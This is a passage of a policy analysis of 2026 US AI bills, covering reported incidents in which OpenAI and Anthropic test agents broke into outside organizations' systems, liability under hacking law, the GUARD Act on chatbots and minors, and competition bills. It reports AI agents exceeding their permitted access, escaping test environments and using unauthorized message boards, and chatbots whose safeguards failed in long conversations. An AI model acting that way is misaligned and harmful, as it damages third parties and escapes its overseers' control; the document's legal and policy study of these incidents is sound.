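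OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

More incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light in the autumn. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions one involving an Australian government website that contained health information, and reports of attempts on the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent researchers also linked the agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry, which had to pause new signups. OpenAI said it was investigating that attack and had notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities.

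A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman asks a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

Lawmakers reacted within days. By July 23, House members had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" to let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Warner introduced his AI AGENT Act on the day of OpenAI's disclosure and cited the attack when he presented it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Citing it was slightly odd, since verifying agents would do little about test agents that were never meant to be online.

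### Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

On September 9, Hawley sent Altman a six-page letter opening an investigation. The letter contained 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley asked for a complete timeline, source code, activity logs and internal communications. He also asked why OpenAI had continued its tests after earlier signs of unauthorized activity, a decision he called "reckless".

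Hawley also accused OpenAI of keeping details from the outside investigators, who could not query the internal research model that he said was involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

Hawley's charge of recklessness depends on what OpenAI knew and when. METR's assessment covered mainly July 7 to 13 and did not determine when the company became aware of the unauthorized behavior, but METR noted that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. If OpenAI's staff knew about those boards in May and kept running hacking tests with reduced safeguards, they knowingly took a serious risk. If they learned of the boards only after the attack, the company may have been careless, but it was not reckless. The internal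 communications that Hawley requested are the best evidence of when staff knew.

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to Altman separately. He wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for judging its models' safety, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The hearing of September 30

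Hawley invited Altman to testify before his subcommittee, and Altman declined. According to Roll Call, OpenAI responded that the invitation arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The senators therefore questioned five outside experts, none of whom had run the tests.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and companies use other AI systems to watch them. He asked for more public disclosure of what models can do, how well their safeguards work and when they misbehave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted Congress to make developers disclose to third parties their incident logs and how much computing power they use to keep AI under control. LaCasse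 reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo expects future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would work inside a developer with the same access as employees and test models throughout development. He also wanted developers to preserve the written reasoning that models produce as they work, so that people could check it.

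These proposals are meant to prevent attacks, but they would also make liability easier to enforce. An incident log would help a plaintiff prove that a developer knew about a danger. A public report of one company's accident would make it harder for another company to claim that it could not have foreseen a similar one.

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also testified. Ohm dealt most directly with who should pay.

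Hawley's fellow Republicans were divided. Scott and Ernst put competition with China first. Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley, at least on transparency, and asked the witnesses about laws on information sharing and incident reporting. The Democrats mostly wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments were not enough, and Blumenthal promoted the testing bill. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

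### The intent problem

The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. If a clerk logs in to a rival company's server with a stolen password, prosecutors have to show that she meant to get in and had no permission. If an AI agent uses the same password as a shortcut on a task, prosecutors cannot charge the agent because it is not a person, and the company running it may not know what it did. The office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, argues in a commentary that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. That is probably true, but it does not settle whether any human committed a felony in this case.

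One clause of the CFAA already covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could use this clause against a company that disabled a model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside world.

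The problem with this theory is that the clause's recklessness standard applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and a company that tried to keep its agents off the internet intended to prevent that access.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this difficulty. In 1991, an appeals court in *United States v. Morris* upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. In 2021, the court in *Bowen v. Porsche* let a case proceed over a remote software update that had damaged a car's system. Morris and Porsche both deliberately sent software to other people's machines, and the damage was the only part they didn't foresee. The cases are good authority against a company that directs an agent at someone else's network, but much weaker against one whose agent escapes from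 a test.

Prosecutors can also rely on willful blindness, the doctrine that someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the doctrine could apply to an organization that deploys highly capable agents and deliberately doesn't ask how they get their results, though it would not apply to one that asked and was still surprised by what its agents did.

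Victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under the CFAA, but they have to show that someone violated it, so they face the same problem. Their case is stronger when the AI company has been warned. Amazon sued Perplexity because Perplexity's AI browser kept shopping on customers' accounts after Amazon had revoked its permission. The court granted a preliminary injunction without requiring a human decision behind each visit, although the injunction is on hold during an appeal. Hugging Face had no chance to object in advance.

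In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI. The order may lead to more prosecutions of people who deliberately use agents to hack, but it can't change what prosecutors must prove.

### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would change

Hawley and Murphy announced their bill the day after the hearing. As MeriTalk describes it, the main provisions are as follows:

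- Provisions of the CFAA would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit a CFAA offense, attempt one or conspire to commit one.

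The rule for developers is the larger change. It punishes a failure to act, so prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone at the company intended to enter the victim's computer. It is also stricter than Hawley suggests in his speeches. He talks about companies that design agents recklessly, which implies that they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The rule's "had reason to know" standard is closer to negligence. According to MeriTalk, his Washington Post op-ed two days before the announcement described charges against companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime.

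For the most capable models, this difference would rarely decide a case. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic measure how well their models can hack, so they could hardly deny knowing what the models can do. The bill refers to an agent's capabilities and does not seem to require knowledge that the agent was likely to misuse them. The parties would therefore argue mostly about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

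A more basic ambiguity in the rule for operators is whose recklessness counts. Hawley's op-ed refers to users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", so he presumably means the operator's. But the phrase about an agent that "recklessly causes" damage could also mean that a court should judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains why this would be hard. Agents can do things that humans could hardly do, so judges and jurors may struggle to imagine a human equivalent. For example, it isn't clear how to apply a reasonable person standard to 700 coordinated agents. The sponsors should specify that they mean the operator's recklessness.

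The bill could help hacked companies, which the AI LEAD Act seems to leave out. Under the CFAA, "any person" who suffers damage or loss can sue, including a business such as Hugging Face. If the bill's new civil liability works the same way, a hacked company could sue to recover its costs without waiting for the government to act.

The bill had little time to become law because, within weeks of the announcement, Congress went out of session until after the midterm elections. On November 9, Dickinson Wright was still describing what would happen if the bill passed.

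### Three kinds of defendant

If a developer tested a new model's hacking ability, as OpenAI did, and the model broke into a hospital's records, the test itself would show that the developer knew the model might be able to hack. A prosecutor would then have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable. The escape alone wouldn't prove this, since good safeguards can fail. The case would be strong if the developer had seen agents get around its controls two months earlier and changed nothing. Leaving a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, as Anthropic did, is harder to classify. It looks like ordinary negligence, which current hacking law would probably not punish but the bill might.

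The bill could not send anyone to prison for the 2026 attacks, because the Constitution bars Congress from making an act a crime after it was committed.

Suppose a furniture wholesaler buys an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent finds a customer's password online, logs in to the customer's accounting system and approves a payment. The wholesaler knowingly ran the agent, but it was reckless only if it had good reason to expect something like this, for example because it had ignored alerts about earlier break-ins or given the agent far more access than the job needed. If it had done neither, the customer would do better to pursue the developer.

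The wholesaler's contract with the developer may determine which of them finally bears the cost. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't stop the hacked customer, who never signed it, from suing the developer, and it can't transfer a criminal charge.

In the last case, a man asks an agent to find the manual for his old boiler. The manual isn't public, so the agent breaks into the manufacturer's server to get it. He knowingly ran an agent and it hacked someone, but his request wasn't reckless, and he should not be liable under any sensible reading of the bill. Alston & Bird's analysis of current law reaches a similar result for conduct that neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated, provided there had been no earlier incidents. The developer would be liable only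 if it lacked reasonable safeguards. If it had them, the manufacturer, which did nothing wrong, would have to pay for its own repairs.

### Strict liability and prison

Ohm's proposals deal with that last possibility. He told the subcommittee that criminal law is useful here, but that prosecutors may struggle to show intent, because lawmakers had people in mind when they made it a requirement. He suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. He wanted strict liability for serious physical injury or death. He also thought that state injury law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already address some of these harms.

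The best reason for strict liability here is that the developer controls the risk and the victim doesn't. A patient whose hospital loses its computers during surgery could not have prevented it, and will never be able to show which safeguard the AI company should have added. If the company has to pay regardless of fault, it has a reason to look for the safeguard itself.

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, makes a related recommendation to hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure. In a statement to the Senate, Arnold pointed out that Congress had already imposed strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. The institute's rule would cover some losses that Ohm's would miss. Hawley's favorite examples are an agent that crashes an emergency room, which could easily injure someone, and one that shuts down a bank,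 which might only cost people money.

Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes strict liability better than it describes his bill, under which a developer with reasonable safeguards can cause harm without having to pay for it.

Strict liability might keep some useful agents off the market. That loss is easier to accept if the liability covers deaths and failed power grids than if it covers a stolen boiler manual, so Ohm is right to limit it to serious harm. Strict liability also works only if the developer can afford to pay. The threat of prison partly solves this problem, because an executive can't insure against a prison sentence or pass it on to shareholders, and bankruptcy doesn't cancel it.

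But there are good reasons to be wary of criminal penalties for accidents:

- Negligence is normally a matter for damages. A prison sentence expresses blame, and an engineer who misconfigured a test doesn't deserve the same kind of blame as a burglar.
- Fear of prosecution could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Two of the organizations that Claude entered learned of it only because Anthropic reviewed its transcripts, and a lawyer whose client might go to prison would think hard before recommending such a review.
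- Companies may respond with paperwork. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document every decision about guardrails, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. The exercise may lead to better decisions, or only to better files.

I think the most serious worry is that criminal penalties could discourage companies from looking for break-ins by their agents, which could leave the public with less information about rogue agents than it has now. The "reason to know" standard reduces the benefit of not looking, but a prosecutor first has to learn that an attack happened. Hawley and Murphy could keep the criminal penalties for developers that knew of earlier break-ins and carried on, protect companies that promptly report what they find, and leave ordinary carelessness to civil suits.

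### The CLAIM Act in the House

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act deals with civil liability. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) appears to describe the same bill, reporting that a House Democrat released a draft on October 7, six days after Hawley and Murphy's announcement. The draft is meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages.

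As described, the draft covers a broader range of injuries than the Hawley-Murphy bill but offers narrower remedies. A family harmed by a chatbot could use the draft's general right to sue, whereas the Senate bill would help them only if an agent had hacked something. But a suit for damages can't send an executive to prison, and it usually comes after the harm. Under the Senate bill, an attorney general could seek an order against an agent that was still attacking.

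Trahan's draft would also complement the bill she and Obernolte proposed in June. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that bill would put binding duties on large developers of frontier models, defined as companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A company with less revenue could still build an agent that hacks a hospital, and a right to damages might be the victims' only protection.

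## Chatbots and children: the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act has come closer to passing than any other AI bill Hawley and Blumenthal have introduced together. It would bar people under 18 from AI companions, chatbots that simulate a continuing personal or emotional relationship. It would also criminalize knowingly or recklessly offering the public a chatbot that draws minors into sexual conversations or induces them to kill themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, according to Medill News Service.

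### Why child protection moved fastest

Supporters of the GUARD Act could point to children who had already died, so their case did not depend on forecasts about future AI. The Judiciary Committee held sessions on the harms of AI chatbots before the federal shutdown of October 2025, according to Children and Screens' *Policy Update October 2025* (2025). Two former Meta researchers also testified about the suppression of internal research into harm from online platforms. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act in April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office.

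About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, mostly for schoolwork and finding information, according to Pew figures cited in Hinduja's *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (2026). In a national study by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, nearly half of teenage users of conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience, ranging from misinformation to the promotion of self-harm. Sixty percent of the teenage users in that study turned to conversational AI for friendship.

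Both sponsors sit on the committee that received the bill, and the bill needs no new agency. More than 60 groups supported it, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of Big Tech that joined them on the day of the vote. By the time it reached the calendar, the bill had 19 cosponsors, 13 of them Democrats.

Broader safety bills fared worse in 2026. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

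### What the bill requires, before and after the amendment

Hinduja credits the committee's rewritten text of S. 3062 to Grassley, but a draft, the US Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), names Hawley as the senator proposing it. Hawley therefore seems to have narrowed his own bill. The main differences are as follows:

| Provision | As introduced, October 2025 | As amended, April 2026 |
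|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI companion | Human-like chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy | Chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets a further test |
| Who must comply | Anyone who owns, operates or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers |
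| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | Also bank, app-store or operating-system records based on verified ID |
| Contractors for age checks | No restriction by country | No firms tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
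| Sexual offense | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting minors | Offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them erotic material |
| Offense on self-harm and violence | Chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces it, whatever the user's age | Chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit it; homicide added |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
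| US attorney general's powers | Subpoenas and general rulemaking | No subpoena clause; rules only within the bill's scope |

The change to age checks affects the most people. Under the October text, an adult would have needed an account and proof of age even to ask ChatGPT to fix a recipe. The amended text would require these only for companions. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically.

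If the age check showed that a user was a minor, the company would have to block that user, and a parent could not override the ban. The ban would apply only when the check *determines* that someone is a minor, so a company that ran a reasonable check would probably not violate it if a boy passed using his father's credit card.

In both versions of the bill, the disclosure rules cover every chatbot. A chatbot could not claim to be human or a licensed professional. The amendment dropped the half-hourly reminder that the user is talking to a machine, but a chatbot would still have to repeat "at reasonably regular intervals" that it provides no medical, legal, financial or psychological services. For a lonely user, the dropped reminder seems at least as important.

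The new crimes also cover every chatbot, including general assistants. The October text would have punished a company for knowingly releasing a chatbot that might solicit a child for sex, even if it never did. Under the amended text, the chatbot has to solicit a child, and the company has to know or recklessly disregard that it does. The penalty is a fine, with no prison term. The amendment also limited the suicide offense to minors, so it would not apply to a company whose chatbot talked a 19-year-old into killing himself.

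The US attorney general could sue over violations of the age-check, disclosure and companion rules. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations but could not collect the bill's civil penalties. The bill does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each of 1,000 children admitted without an age check as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

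Neither version lets families sue, which is surprising in a bill from Hawley, who told the 2023 hearing that rights that people cannot enforce in court mean nothing. A bereaved parent would still have to sue under state law, or under the AI LEAD Act if it passed. The loss of the subpoena clause could also matter, because the best evidence of what a chatbot told a child is in the company's logs.

### A homework assistant, a game character and a therapist

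Under the amended definition, a chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained personal relationship or an emotional interaction and also does at least one of the following:

- persistently responds in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to the user;
- engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures from the user;
- keeps up an identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

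A tool is exempt if it gives only "contextualized replies", which the bill does not define, and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose.

A homework assistant might remember from week to week that a 14-year-old struggles with fractions. Memory alone does not make it a companion, since recalling a weak spot in math is neither affection nor a persona. But if she types that she cried over a test, and the assistant replies that it is sorry and suggests a break, she has made an emotional disclosure, and a court could find that the assistant simulated an emotional interaction. The bill doesn't specify how many such exchanges would make the assistant a companion. A cautious company might program it to change the subject whenever a pupil mentioned her feelings, which would be bad for a pupil in danger.

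A character in a game is more likely to count as a companion because it presents itself as fictional and keeps the same persona. A blacksmith who only haggles over swords simulates no relationship and may also qualify for the exemption for narrow tools. A squire who travels with the player for forty hours, remembers past quarrels and says he would die for them looks like a companion. If a language model wrote his lines, the studio would have to keep teenagers from interacting with him. If human writers had scripted every line, he would not be a chatbot under the bill, even if the player became attached to him.

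A therapy chatbot probably counts too, because its users regularly disclose their emotions and a warm reply simulates emotional interaction. This is so even though the amendment removed the October text's reference to "therapeutic communication". A minor could not use the chatbot even if a doctor recommended it. Adults could, but it would have to keep telling them that it does not provide psychological services, even though it was built to offer something close to them.

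Hinduja supports the new crimes and the disclosure rules but thinks the definition of a companion fails. He complains that an ordinary assistant would become a companion "the moment a teen types that she had a bad day", because the clause on emotional disclosures depends on what the user does. He also argues that every assistant with a name has a consistent character, so the clause on personas would cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

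His point about emotional disclosures is good, as the homework example shows, but his point about personas goes too far. A named assistant that explains a tax form wouldn't meet the definition, because the chatbot must also present itself as a being, character or "social entity" and simulate a relationship or emotional interaction.

Hinduja also argues that banning minors from companion chatbots would not have helped Adam Raine, whose conversations with ChatGPT reportedly moved from homework to confiding over several months. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that the definition covers ChatGPT, because the bill would then have barred Adam from using it. The objection does not affect his more general point that the same shift can happen with any assistant, so the law should regulate what a chatbot does deep into a conversation, whatever kind of product it is.

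His proposed definition would cover only chatbots that meet both the emotional test and the persona test. That could exempt a nameless chatbot that told a child every night that it loved her. He also wants the law to consider a company's design choices, such as long memory or dialogue that makes users feel bad about leaving. This is a better idea, since a company controls those choices but not what a teenager types.

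New York has taken a similar approach with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. It bans "unsafe" features when a chatbot talks to a minor, including flattery and claims to have human emotions. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a chatbot also may not draw on what a child said about her health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A homework assistant could still remember a child's work on fractions. Banning features does not remove the problem of vague wording. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum wondered where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

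### Privacy and free speech

Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute told Medill News Service that age verification becomes identity verification because it usually relies on biometrics or government ID. She worried about political dissidents and people with sensitive medical questions, who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, supported the bill in committee but raised concerns about privacy and security.

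Huddleston described age checks for every chatbot user, which the October text required and the amended text does not. The change answers much of her objection, provided companies can tell which of their products are companions. If they can't, they may well check everyone to be safe, or exclude minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, predicted something like this before the vote. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* quotes its warning that companies facing legal uncertainty "won't parse small distinctions".

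The sponsors address privacy concerns by limiting how companies handle data. Companies could collect only what they needed to check age, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell it or keep it longer than necessary. If they accepted proof of age from an app store, fewer companies would have to see anyone's passport. These rules would reduce the risk of a leak, but they wouldn't let adults talk to a companion chatbot anonymously.

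Blumenthal warned the committee that companies would invoke the First Amendment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, thinks they would probably lose. He told Medill that AI companies have a "more diluted" interest in speech than social media companies, which have used the First Amendment successfully. His argument is plausible for the companies' own rights, but adult users also have a right to receive lawful speech. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that case was about material that states may keep from children, and most of what an AI companion writes is not pornography. The sponsors seem to have expected a legal challenge, because the amended bill would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it.

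Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposes the bill, fears that a ban would produce a generation without AI skills. Minors could still use chatbots that are not companions, so this objection also depends on how the bill defines a companion. A more worrying possibility, which Hinduja predicts, is that some teenagers would switch to offshore services or to models on their own devices, where nobody is required to notice a crisis. It is unclear how many would switch, and the ban could still protect those who didn't.

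### Parental control as the alternative

Cruz voted for the GUARD Act and immediately asked for changes to the ban, citing a Texas school that he said had achieved extraordinary results with AI. He chairs the Commerce Committee, which on August 5, 2026, approved the CHATBOT Act, a bill he wrote with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. It would establish parental controls and privacy protections for minors who use chatbots, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

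The two bills differ on who decides whether a child can use a companion chatbot. If a mother thinks one would help her shy 16-year-old practice conversation, the GUARD Act would still forbid it. A law that relied on parental control would leave the choice to her, but it would do least for a child who hides the chatbot from his parents or whose parents never open the settings, while Blumenthal and Hawley's ban would not depend on parents' attention.

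Relying on parents has not satisfied the critics of bans either. The EFF's objection is the title of Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, argued that parents should use the tools they already have and that the committee's bills would replace their judgment with federal mandates. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, is friendlier to parental controls. It favors them alongside transparency and narrow safeguards, and opposes age verification and blanket bans.

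The House has also preferred parental controls. Its Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which passed 267 to 117 on June 29, would require them for chatbots, games and messaging, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Chatbots are a small part of the package. Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) reports that it would also block private messaging for children under 13 and require age checks on pornographic websites. States could pass stricter laws, a concession that the Democrat Frank Pallone won from the bill's Republican sponsor, Brett Guthrie.

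The KIDS Act doesn't explicitly require age checks on chatbots, but it may lead to them. Mullin argued that platforms with duties toward users they know to be minors would start collecting more information about all users' ages. If he is right, the House approach would have some of the GUARD Act's privacy drawbacks without its ban on companions.

The GUARD Act went on the Senate calendar on May 11, but the Senate had not voted on it by the start of December. A House companion, introduced around the time of the committee vote, still had the broader October language in August, according to Hinduja. On October 21, the sponsors sent Google nine questions about AI in schools and children's emotional dependence on it (Keith 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*). Two weeks later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to strengthen online protections for minors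 (Aaro 2026, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

Senators have several alternatives to the GUARD Act. In June, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced another chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). At its August meeting the Commerce Committee also approved Markey's bill to limit how long chatbots keep minors' personal data, with a default of 30 days. Senators agree that children need protection, but the bills take different approaches, which gives senators a reason to hold off on any one bill and wait for another.

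### Does the GUARD Act address frontier risk?

The GUARD Act is an AI safety bill in the broad sense, because it addresses serious harms such as a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, but it does almost nothing about the dangers of frontier models. It has no compute threshold and does not require testing for dangerous capabilities. A company could release a general assistant capable of helping an amateur make a pathogen and still comply, as long as the assistant told users that it was not human and not a doctor, had no companion features and did not harm minors in the ways the bill criminalizes. If the company kept the model for its own staff, it would have no duties under the bill.

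The amendment moved the bill further from frontier risk. The October text would have made it a crime to design or develop certain chatbots, whereas the amended text criminalizes only making them publicly available. It also forbids the attorney general from writing rules on the development or deployment of AI outside the bill's scope, so a future attorney general worried about loss of control couldn't use the law to require safety tests.

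There is still a technical connection to concerns about AI agents. Hinduja notes that ChatGPT's safeguards seem to have worked early in Adam Raine's sessions and failed later. A developer that can't keep a chatbot to its rules through a long conversation has a small version of the problem people worry about with agents. The GUARD Act's ban would address this by keeping children from using the chatbot, but the fault would remain for adults.

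The criminal provisions might push companies to fix the fault, but, like the penalties in the Hawley-Murphy bill, they could also discourage companies from looking for it. Hinduja's proposal to require tests of long conversations would make companies look for it anyway. It would also bring the GUARD Act closer to the testing bill, though companies would be testing for a different danger.

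## Whether the bills shift power to large firms or to the state

Critics accuse these bills of giving control of AI to the largest companies and to the government. One bill could do both, because an agency that licenses only a few firms may come to depend on them. But much of the criticism dates from 2023, when the senators wanted to license AI developers, and it doesn't apply well to some of their later bills.

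### How much antimonopoly law the bills contain

Although Hawley wanted to ban mergers by the largest companies in 2021, none of his AI bills would block a merger or split up a company. The closest S. 2938, the testing bill, comes to competition policy is a clause that counts an erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse AI incident. Read literally, the "and" means an incident has to damage all three, which the sponsors probably did not intend. The bill also requires the department's plan for Congress to assess whether the tested systems could threaten competition.

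The Energy Department could use these clauses to study a model that recommends prices to most of the hotels in a city. If the model learned to keep prices high at every hotel, the department could record this and warn Congress, but it could not order the hotels to stop using the model or the developer to change it. The clauses are also about the behavior of AI systems, while most monopolies come from the actions of companies. If a developer bought its three closest rivals, the purchase would harm competition, but probably no one would call it an AI incident.

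Employers can report job losses, which a laboratory can't measure either. Hawley and Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) as S. 3108 on November 5, 2025. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, every publicly traded company and federal agency would tell the Labor Department how many people it had laid off, hired or begun substantially retraining because of AI. It would also report the vacancies it had decided not to fill for that reason. The department would publish the figures and the data behind them a month later.

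Under the bill, an insurer that replaced 200 claims clerks with software, hired 15 people to run it and left 40 other posts empty would report all three numbers. But the word "substantially" is open to interpretation. If the insurer was also losing customers, it could attribute the layoffs to weak demand, or to AI to impress its investors. The bill contains no penalty for filing a false report or failing to file one.

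*Reason* calls the wording ambiguous and suspects that the senators want the figures so that the government can interfere more easily with business decisions. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, quotes his simpler reason that "good policy starts with good data". Both may be right about the motive, but if the data showed that AI had eliminated few jobs, Hawley would lose one of his main arguments against the companies.

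S. 3108 accommodates small companies more than S. 2938 does. The Labor Department would decide which private companies have to report, and their duties would have to be "proportionate to the size and capacity" of each. The bill was still in the Senate's health, education and labor committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. The committee may be more receptive to a new version if Sanders becomes chair. Senator Marsha Blackburn has copied the reporting idea in a much larger bill, which would require companies and agencies to report AI's effects on jobs every quarter, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Another summary from her office includes an Energy Department testing program with the same name as the one in S. 2938.

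The strongest competition rules are in a bill about military purchasing, the *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025). Warren and Eric Schmitt, Missouri's other Republican senator, introduced it as S. 1775 on May 15, 2025. They had first introduced it in December 2024, according to Schmitt's statement on Capitol Releases. In a summary, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) says the Defense Department had awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and warns against terms that make it expensive to switch providers.

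If the Defense Department keeps its records with one cloud company and can't easily move them, that company has an advantage when the department buys an AI model, even if a rival's model is better. S. 1775 would require a competition for every purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or a large AI model. The department would have to lower barriers to small businesses and, where feasible and safe, prefer technology that lets programs move between clouds. Suppliers could not train commercial products on government data without permission. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would report every year on how concentrated the AI market is.

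*Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), a release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, says that S. 1775 "reins in Big Tech monopolies". That is too much to expect from one department's purchasing rules, but the bill would at least change who can win a contract, which S. 2938 would not. It would do little for AI safety, since a small company that won a contract because of it would not have to show that its model was any safer. Modern Action still listed S. 1775 in the Armed Services Committee in June 2026. The bill's first market report would be due on January 15, 2027, twelve days after the current Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to change at least that date if they reintroduce it.

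### The entrenchment argument

In June 2023 Senator Josh Hawley published five principles for AI legislation, one of which would have required companies working on generative AI models to get a license (Hawley's office, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*). Critics argue that licenses and compulsory tests entrench large companies because compliance costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. Start-ups, universities and groups of volunteers may therefore drop out, leaving the largest companies with fewer rivals.

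Many critics add that the large companies know this and ask for regulation because of it. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said companies selling closed models see open ones as competition they would sometimes "rather just see go away". Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was building an open copy of Meta's training data, feared that Congress would give control of AI to a few companies that had "proactively shaped the debate". William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now".

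Falcon had little evidence for this beyond the timing. Altman had endorsed a licensing agency at the Senate hearing three weeks earlier. Falcon said he didn't want to feed conspiracy theories, and the argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. If small developers can't afford to comply, they will disappear whether or not Altman was sincere.

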